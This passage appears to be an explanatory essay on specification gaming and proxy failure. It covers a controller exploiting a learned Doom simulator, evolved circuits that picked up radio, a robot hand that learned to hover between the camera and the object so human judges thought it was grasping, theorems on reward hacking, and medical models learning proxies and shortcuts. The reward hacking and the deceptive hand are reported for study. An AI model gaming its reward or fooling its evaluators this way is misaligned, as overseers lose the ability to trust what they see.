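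In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. No movement has this effect in the real game. The predicting network had learned only from random play, so it could be badly wrong about situations that random play rarely produced, and training rewarded the controller for reaching those situations. The controller also received the network's internal state as input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory, which makes the engine's weaknesses much easier to exploit.

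Their remedy was to make the imitation less predictable. The second network gives probabilities for what comes next, and a setting called the temperature determines how much chance enters when the program picks one of the possibilities. At a high temperature, a trick that relies on the network making one particular mistake will often fail. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each of them in 100 real games. The average survival times, in time steps, were:

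| Temperature | In the imitation | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survives for 210 steps in the real game. The two controllers with almost perfect training scores did no better than that, and choosing by training score would have meant picking the worst of the five. The objective, to survive, was correct and was the same in training as in the real game.

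At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the imitated monsters never fire, whatever the player does, because the network always predicts that nothing will happen. The controller could score well without discovering a trick, so its failure in the real game is evidence of a bad imitation, not of an agent that exploited one. A designer who saw only the training score could not have told the difference. Raising the temperature helped up to a point, after which the imitation became too hard to learn from. Even at the best setting, survival in the real game varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556 steps. The researchers could find that setting only by testing in the real game, which would not be possible for every task.

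### A circuit that picked up the radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment that avoided faulty simulators by testing physical circuits. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are difficult to put on a chip, so he tried to do without them. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far, searched for ways to connect ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. A computer set the switches for each candidate, measured the circuit's output and scored it.

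The score rewarded an output close to the target frequency and constant over 20 measurements, which together took 2 milliseconds. It also rewarded stronger outputs, even if they were only noise. Layzell added this because transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance, so rewarding oscillation alone gave the search nothing to start from.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, which happened to be steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the board acted as an aerial, and an open switch made the input sensitive enough to detect the signal. When someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits,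 its output voltage rose.

The reward was partly at fault here, because it rewarded amplified noise. Other circuits from the same laboratory show the problem of unstated rules more clearly. Some oscillated properly until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. A circuit that had stopped worked again after the computer reset its switches, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set them in the original order. Others worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because it formed part of their path to earth. These circuits really did what the score rewarded. Layzell surely also wanted oscillators that would keep working when somebody unplugged a nearby tool or instrument, but the score didn't reward this.

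None of this required a fault in the physics. A programmer can correct the force that moves a surfing seeker, but an engineer cannot remove radio waves from the world and can only shield the circuit from them or test it in several places. Bird and Layzell also saw an advantage in a physical circuit's exposure to outside influences. A simulated circuit can respond only to influences that a programmer has included, so in their view a simulation could not have evolved a new sensor in this way. They accepted that such circuits do not always work elsewhere.

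### Letting a person judge

People found the idle StarCraft agents and the radio by looking, not from the scores. After the boat race, Clark and Amodei suggested having a person judge success in the first place. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, turned that idea into a working method, which OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains.

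1. The agent acts, at first at random, and a person sees two short video clips of its behaviour.
2. The person chooses the clip that comes closer to the goal.
3. The system fits a reward function to these choices, so that clips the person prefers receive higher totals.
4. The agent trains on this learned reward, and the system asks the person about new pairs of clips, chosen where it is least certain which is better.

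Christiano and colleagues solved complex tasks with human feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, and the result was less elegant. In the driving game Enduro, they trained an agent to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, although the game's score would not have rewarded keeping level. People can therefore use their judgement to convey goals that are difficult to write down, and doing so took little time in these tests.

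A human judge sees only clips of the system's behaviour. In one task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object while people watched through a single camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

This follows from how the method works. Suppose that two positions of the hand, one holding the object and one merely in front of it, produce almost the same picture. A person who sees only the picture will approve of both equally, which gives the learned reward no basis for ranking one above the other. Holding an object takes fine control of the fingers and hovering in front of it does not, so trial and error will probably reach the hovering position first. Dharna and colleagues describe the robot as deceptively shaping what people see. The result was deceptive, but nothing in the account requires the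 robot to have had any notion of a camera or a judge, since training strengthened whichever movements people approved of.

OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge, so people could tell whether the hand was at the object or in front of it. The judges and the learning method stayed the same. This fix suits tasks where the missing information can be made visible and somebody knows to show it. OpenAI concedes that the method performs only as well as the judge's sense of what correct behaviour looks like, and that a judge who does not understand the task will give less useful feedback.

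### Flawed rewards and loose environments

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues divide such cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the agent earns it by behaviour that follows the scoring rules but defeats their purpose, as in CoastRunners. The usual remedy is to change the reward. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or missing rule in the environment lets the agent avoid the challenge. The remedy is usually to correct the environment or enforce the missing rule.

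Dharna and colleagues call the division between the groups fuzzy, because the reward and the constraints of the environment specify the task jointly. They put the endless running with the environmental cases because the researchers changed both the environment and the reward to stop it, but say it could easily have gone with the flawed-reward cases. They also say that the StarCraft agents that left the battle would have counted as a case of flawed reward if the team had penalised them for leaving instead of changing the boundary. The grasping hand is in the reward group because human judgement supplied the reward, although the fix was to add white lines to the picture.

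We can't diagnose the fault in a system from how it was repaired, since two different repairs may have the same effect. A solid wall around the hide-and-seek area makes leaving impossible, and a penalty of 10 points per step outside makes leaving worse than anything that can happen inside. A well-trained hider would stay in either way. The original fault was the same, and the choice of repair reflects what the researchers found convenient.

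A better test is to keep the reward and ask what would happen in an environment without the fault. The controllers with the best training scores in the imitation of Doom failed in the real game, so the imitation was at fault. For box surfing, we can imagine the same game with correct forces, in which a seeker could not ride a box and the reward would need no change. But in CoastRunners the agent was already playing the real game, so only a different reward would have made it race.

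The test gives no clear answer for the endless running. A child in an open field could walk backwards for ever behind a board, so the simulator had no physical error to correct. The missing rule was that players stay in the area. People understand this as part of hide-and-seek, but it does not follow from the laws of motion or from the aim of keeping out of sight. Until designers write such a rule into either the environment or the reward, it is equally missing from both.

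## Targets that stand in for health, and why proxies fail

The objectives of medical prediction models can also differ from what people want, even though these models do not explore an environment or exploit glitches in a simulator. A hospital has records of deaths, bills and written reports, but not of how ill a patient would have become without treatment or how much extra care she needs. Whoever builds a model has to choose the label from what is recorded. The label is then a proxy, like the points in CoastRunners, and a model can predict it very well without giving clinicians the information they want.

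### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted doctors to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients, which costs less and is safer for low-risk patients because hospital stays carry their own risks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses its data.

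The researchers compared models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of patients, neural networks scored 0.86. Logistic regression, an older method that gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds up the weights, scored 0.77.

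Another method in the comparison was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. It learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The AAAS meeting abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, and hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care. The care was so effective that asthmatic patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek treatment sooner.

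The rule therefore fitted the records, but it would have been dangerous as a guide to admission, because the two uses need different probabilities. From the records, a model can learn

P(death | the patient's features, the care such patients usually receive)

where P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. A doctor who is deciding whether to send somebody home needs

P(death | the patient's features, care at home)

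Suppose that 6 in 100 asthmatic patients die when treated in intensive care, and 25 in 100 would die at home. A model that predicts a 6 per cent risk for them matches the records. But if the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8 per cent, the asthmatic patients lose the care that made their risk low, and 25 in 100 die.

Testing the model on patients held back from training would not reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same care. A model corrected to assign asthma a higher risk would probably score slightly worse on them. The objective was therefore at fault by the test used for CoastRunners.

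The researchers decided the neural networks were too risky to use on patients. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they knew how to remove, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients. But they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight. The case is evidence of a danger that people caught before the rule harmed any patients.

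Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 1,542 had died. The model adds together separate risk curves for most features and for some pairs of features. It scored an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The pattern was in the data, so a more accurate model still learned it.

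In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual care. The same label can be wrong for a doctor deciding whom to admit. The ideal data for the doctor would come from asthmatic patients sent home without regard to their asthma, but collecting it would be unethical.

### Cost in place of need

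Many American health systems run programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk-prediction tools to help choose patients. By industry estimates, these tools assess about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

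The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The tool gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The score was supposed to reflect health needs, but the manufacturer had trained the tool to predict the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. The tool did not use race as an input.

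Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues also found that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients.

The tool was built to predict cost, and by that measure it treated the two groups almost equally. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The disparity arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to travel to a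 clinic or take time off work, and that some Black patients distrust the health system or receive different treatment from doctors. A model that predicts bills accurately has to give different scores to equally ill patients whose bills will differ, so improving its accuracy would not have removed the disparity.

To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different targets, again without race as an input. They then examined the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest:

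| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model ranked highest. The change also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters only if the goal is to find them.

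The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict, so the experiment with labels is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

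The hospital's doctors had the final say over many patients and could have corrected the scores, but they changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores would have made it 26.9 per cent.

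Obermeyer and colleagues do not think it was foolish to predict cost. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It probably understates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor and so have undiagnosed illnesses.

In an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus recommend that builders draw a causal model, a diagram of what influences what in the data. For the cost label, the diagram would show that both health and access to care affect cost. For the pneumonia records, it would show that asthma affects treatment and that treatment affects survival. Kusner and Loftus warn that many diagrams can fit the same data, so builders also need experiments or expert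 knowledge. In the pneumonia project, doctors supplied that knowledge when asked about asthma.

### Labels that a program read from reports

Some medical labels are false, unlike the death records and bills, which were accurate but which people misinterpreted. Models that look for disease in chest X-rays usually train on public collections too large for radiologists to label by hand, so the compilers run programs that extract diagnoses from the reports radiologists wrote at the time. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) examines four such collections, which contain between 112,120 and 377,110 images each.

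In one example, a patient with a fever and a history of lymphoma had an X-ray to check for pneumonia. The radiologist reported no sign of pneumonia, but the rule-based labelling program labelled the image as showing it because the program mishandled negative mentions of the disease. Such programs also have trouble with uncertain phrases such as "cannot exclude effusion" (fluid around the lungs). Some collections keep a separate label for uncertain findings, while others often reduce them to yes or no. Most programs also give one label to the whole report, which may not match what a particular image shows. Rafferty and colleagues had two radiologists review some of the labels in two of the collections, and the radiologists often disagreed with the labels.

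False labels affect testing as well as training, because researchers often score a model against labels from the same program. Suppose the program mislabels 10 images in 100. A model that diagnosed every patient correctly would score 90 per cent, while one that reproduced the program's mistakes would score 100. A model cannot reproduce all the mistakes, because they come from the wording of the report and it receives only the image. But it can learn mistakes that correlate with something visible in the image. For example, if radiologists often mention ruling out pneumonia in patients with a certain kind of tube, and the program misreads this as a diagnosis, the model may learn to diagnose pneumonia from the tube.

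Rafferty and colleagues recommend that experts check a representative part of each collection to give researchers a trustworthy set of test cases. This check would expose false labels, but it might not reveal a model's reliance on marks that a particular hospital leaves on its images, because those marks can predict even a correct label.

### Goodhart's law

Economists described the general problem with proxies long before these models existed. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks something people care about tends to stop tracking it once the measure becomes a target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, credit it to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on monetary management in the United Kingdom. One of their examples is universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their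 ratings.

The asthma rule fits the law closely. Asthma was associated with survival as long as hospitals treated it as a danger, and that association would have ended if they had used it to decide whom to send home. The cost label fits less well, because cost already understated the needs of Black patients before anybody used it to allocate care.

Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb with no stated conditions, so a designer cannot use it to predict whether a particular proxy will fail. Two mathematical results are more definite, but they depend on assumptions that a real hospital may not meet.

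### Leaving something out when resources are limited

Russell warned about objectives that leave out something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove conditions under which optimising such an objective must eventually leave people worse off. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources prevent her from having unlimited amounts of all of them. She gives a system an objective that rewards only J of the L attributes. The system then keeps changing the world so that its score approaches the highest achievable value, or grows without limit if there is no such value.

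Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise its score, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible level may be tolerable. The second theorem describes when it is not. Call the person's utility U, and suppose that for every number u, the achievable states with U of at least u form a bounded set. Roughly, this means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. Then, if a missing attribute can fall low enough, optimising the incomplete objective eventually pushes U below any given level.

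A hospital, for example, has 10 units of nursing time to divide between two services. It gives a units to a service that managers measure and b units to one that they don't. The true value of the division is ln a + ln b. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as the number grows, so each extra unit given to a service adds less value than the one before. The system maximises only a.

| a | b | True value |
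|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Moving a small amount of time from b to a changes the true value at a rate of 1/a − 1/b. This rate is positive while a is less than 5 and negative afterwards, so the true value rises until a reaches 5 and then falls. A manager who started at a = 1 and checked the results at 2, 3, 4 and 5 would see the target and the true value improve together every time. She might reasonably conclude that a was a good target, even though any further increase in a would lower the true value.

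The harm in this example depends on its assumptions. If a rule guaranteed the unmeasured service at least 3 units, the system would stop at a = 7 with a true value of 3.04, still higher than at the start. If the true value were a + b, every division would have a true value of 10 and maximising a would do no harm. Harm can grow without limit only if nothing stops the unmeasured attribute from falling and extra units either add less and less value or require giving up more and more of other things.

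Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a website that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The system optimises only two of these, and whichever two the designer chooses, the total value of all four eventually falls below its starting level.

They also prove that two remedies work under further assumptions. If the system can keep every attribute missing from its objective unchanged, any gain in its score is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when nobody has a complete list of the attributes. Alternatively, the person can revise the objective at regular intervals to reward whatever currently matters most per unit of resources. In the nursing example, she would reward *a* until it passes 5, then switch to *b*. This is sure to help only if the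 system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the time between revisions. If it might waste resources without limit, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* draws on the economics of contracts, which deals with the same problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that perfect reward specification, like a contract that covers every eventuality, is routinely impossible. Businesses often sign an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it when they know more, much as designers can revise a system's objective after seeing its results.

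### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse and colleagues ask whether improving a policy by the proxy could ever make it worse by the true reward. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of the proxy. The two rewards are "hackable" if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The proxy gives π a higher reward than π′, although π′ has the higher true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are "unhackable", and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

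They illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic, worth 1 point, to cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal is possible, so leaving something out is sometimes safe. Ignoring differences in value can be safe too. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 point causes no reversal. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy ranks the attic and the bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

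The safe proxies are safe only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random, the proxy that omits the kitchen can rank a worse policy above a better one. A policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. A policy that cleans the attic nine times in ten and always cleans the kitchen scores only 0.9 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.9.

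The main theorem generalises this. If a system can choose among all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The proof treats a policy's expected reward as a weighted sum. The reward for each action in each situation is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less if there is discounting. When those frequencies can vary freely and the two rewards weight them differently, some small change in the frequencies raises one total and lowers the other.

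The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations and actions, and that the reward depends only on the current situation and action. It makes no assumption about how the system learns. The result still holds if the system is limited to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. If the system is instead limited to a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy normally exists, but the designer still has to find it.

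Obermeyer and colleagues used hospital data to simulate two rules for filling the programme's places, which were enough for 1.3 per cent of the patients. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted cost captured 10.0 per cent of all costs and 4.7 per cent of all active chronic conditions. Choosing those with the most predicted conditions captured 6.7 per cent of costs and 7.6 per cent of conditions. If we treat each rule as a policy, the two rank in opposite orders on cost and illness, so cost is a hackable proxy for illness.

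Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it counts every reversal, including those that a learning system would never come across. For example, a dishwashing reward would rank a policy that solves climate change low, but this does no harm because an agent learning to wash dishes will not find that policy by accident. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. This definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. If the hospital normally kept a near 3, where the true value is 3.04, moving to a = 9.9 would count as hacking, but moving to a = 6 would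 not, because the true value there is 3.18.

### How far the theorems reach

Neither result estimates how often proxies fail. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that reallocates resources until it approaches the best possible score. The cost-prediction tool only ranked patients for a limited number of places, and its harm came from a mismatch between cost and health need that was already in the billing data. The theorem would be more relevant to a system that could redirect a hospital's whole budget year after year.

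Skalse and colleagues' result applies to almost every proxy, which limits what a designer can learn from it. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking, and report that developers who train systems on learned rewards have usually avoided hacking by taking some care. Experiments are needed to show how the risk changes as systems become more capable.

Both papers support limiting how far a system optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that study this approach. In the nursing example, the ideal limit would be a = 5. A manager who records only a cannot find that point, because nothing about a itself changes there. She would have to measure the other service at least occasionally.

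## The view that the system learned the wrong thing: shortcuts in diagnosis

A diagnostic model can learn the wrong thing even when a hospital chooses the right label. Suppose radiologists have correctly marked every X-ray in a collection as showing pneumonia or not, and the model is trained to match their marks. These marks record what doctors want to know, unlike the cost of a patient's care. But the model may still base its answers on something other than the lungs, such as traces left by a particular X-ray machine.

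Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trace many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks to this problem, which they call shortcut learning. They illustrate it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places, so it had learned to go by position.

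The labels were correct, and the researchers wanted the network to classify the pictures correctly. But on the training pictures, using shape worked no better than using position.

The network's design also affects which shortcuts it can learn. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in a picture. Training on more pictures is a less reliable remedy, because many misleading patterns also occur in the real world. Cows usually stand on grass, so most of a million photographs of cows will show grass too.

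Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people's expectations determine which rule is the intended one. In medicine, an unexpected rule can be valuable, because a feature that doctors don't look for may be a discovery. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) describes networks that use photographs of the back of the eye to accurately predict a person's age, blood pressure and smoking status. An unexpected rule does harm when the feature it uses is connected with the disease only where the training data came from.

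### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known medical case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. Only 1.2 per cent of the NIH X-rays and 1.0 per cent of Indiana's were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's.

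The researchers trained one network on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both, and kept Indiana's for testing. The networks' AUCs were:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

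The networks trained at NIH or Mount Sinai did worse at the other hospital than at their own. Their lower scores at Indiana could be due to chance, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The score of 0.931 is more puzzling, because the network trained on both hospitals reached it only when the test mixed patients from the two. On Mount Sinai patients alone, that network was about as good as the one trained there, and on NIH patients alone it was slightly worse than the one trained there.

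A small example shows how recognising the hospital can produce such a rise. Hospital A has 40 patients with pneumonia and 60 without, and hospital B has 10 with it and 240 without. A program ignores the lungs and ranks everyone at A above everyone at B. There are 50 × 300 = 15,000 ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't, and the AUC is the share of these pairs that the program ranks correctly:

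- In 40 × 240 = 9,600 pairs, the patient with pneumonia is at A and the other at B, so the program ranks them correctly.
- In 10 × 60 = 600 pairs, the patient with pneumonia is at B and the other at A, so the program ranks them wrongly.
- In the remaining 4,800 pairs, both patients are at the same hospital. The program ranks them equally, which counts as half a correct answer.

The AUC is (9,600 + 2,400) ÷ 15,000 = 0.80, although within either hospital the program does no better than guessing. Suppose a network also reads the lungs well enough to rank 70 per cent of the same-hospital pairs correctly. If it still ranks everyone at A above everyone at B, it gets 9,600 + 3,360 = 12,960 pairs right, for an AUC of 0.86.

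The real figures fit this pattern. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, they got an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. By the same arithmetic, a network that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and had an AUC of 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, would reach about 0.93 overall. The network trained on both hospitals probably did not separate them so completely, but recognising the hospital would be enough to explain its score.

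A separate network, trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

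To test whether networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every set, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5 per cent, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9 per cent and NIH 0.1 per cent, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. As the difference between the hospitals' rates grew, the network did better on new patients from those hospitals and generally worse at Indiana.

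This experiment is the best evidence for the view that the system learned the wrong thing. The researchers removed the gap between the two hospitals and Indiana by changing only which patients were in the training set, not the objective or the labels. The objective appears to be at fault by the test used for CoastRunners, since a network that recognises hospitals scores higher on the mixed collection than one that reads only lungs, but it did not have to change for the gap to close. Similar rebalancing could not have corrected the cost label, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

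This case is less clear-cut than the stars and moons example. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, so part of the difference between hospitals came from labelling. The network trained on both hospitals also had the highest score at Indiana, 0.815, so learning to recognise hospitals did not stop it from learning something useful about pneumonia. However, Indiana had so few cases that this lead could be due to chance.

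Using a model only in the hospital where it was trained doesn't remove the risk of shortcuts. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without a single error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients, at 41.1 against 32.8 per cent, so a model could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis.

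Testing at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to find the tube. Such a network would do well at any hospital where most of these patients already had a tube, but it could miss an untreated patient in the emergency department, who needs the diagnosis most.

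### Typefaces, ink and beer

Mixing hospitals caused similar trouble during the COVID-19 pandemic. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021) found that networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays performed much worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. Müller and Berens (2026) explain in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* that in one widely used collection, almost all the positive cases came from a single source, while the negative ones came from other hospitals and periods. The networks learned to rely on signs of the source, such as left and right markers, annotations and patterns at the edge of the image.

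Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI* adds that the networks relied on how the patient was positioned. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) explains that patients X-rayed lying down with a portable machine are often severely ill, while outpatients usually stand. A network that recognises the position may therefore identify the sickest patients without detecting the disease, and it would be least useful for people who have just fallen ill.

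A system that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs may learn to use ink or rulers as a shortcut. A doctor who already suspects melanoma may draw on the skin around a mole or lay a ruler beside it, so ink and rulers can appear more often with cancers than with harmless moles. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) warn of this risk in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. A clinic could check whether ink affects the diagnosis by photographing the same moles with and without it. If the diagnosis changes, the ink is responsible.

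Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of the American hospital group Dartmouth Health chose to train networks on a task that should have been impossible, telling from a knee X-ray whether the patient drank beer or ate refried beans. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that they used over 25,000 X-rays. The networks reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

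Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes the result to clues such as differences in equipment and clinic. When the researchers tried to remove one clue, the networks found others. Some clues may have been real features of the patients, since beer drinkers might differ from other people in sex or build. Even so, the result does not show that beer changes the knee. If a researcher had got the same AUC for a habit that could plausibly affect the knee, such as running, they might have published it as a medical discovery.

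### Detecting a feature and relying on it

Judy Gichoya and colleagues (2022) showed that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans with high accuracy. *Hearsay* (2026) notes that human readers do no better than chance at this. The finding doesn't show that diagnostic networks base their answers partly on race. A network trained to recognise race learns to find signs of it that a network trained to find pneumonia may not use. Schilling and colleagues make the same point about their knee X-rays, writing that showing a network can learn to spot something "merely establishes potential".

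To show that a system relies on a suspected feature, researchers have to break the link between that feature and the disease and see whether the diagnosis gets worse. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* reports such a test. Its networks could predict five patient traits and 14 facts about hospital procedure from an X-ray, including the model of scanner (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the request as a priority (0.79). These predictions showed only that the information was available in the X-rays.

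The researchers then tested the fracture network on different groups of patients. Its AUC was 0.78 on a random group and 0.67 on a group in which patient traits no longer predicted fractures. When neither patient traits nor hospital procedure predicted fractures, its AUC was 0.52, which was not reliably better than guessing. Balancing the group may also have left harder cases, but that would not easily explain a fall to chance, so the network had apparently learned very little about fractures themselves.

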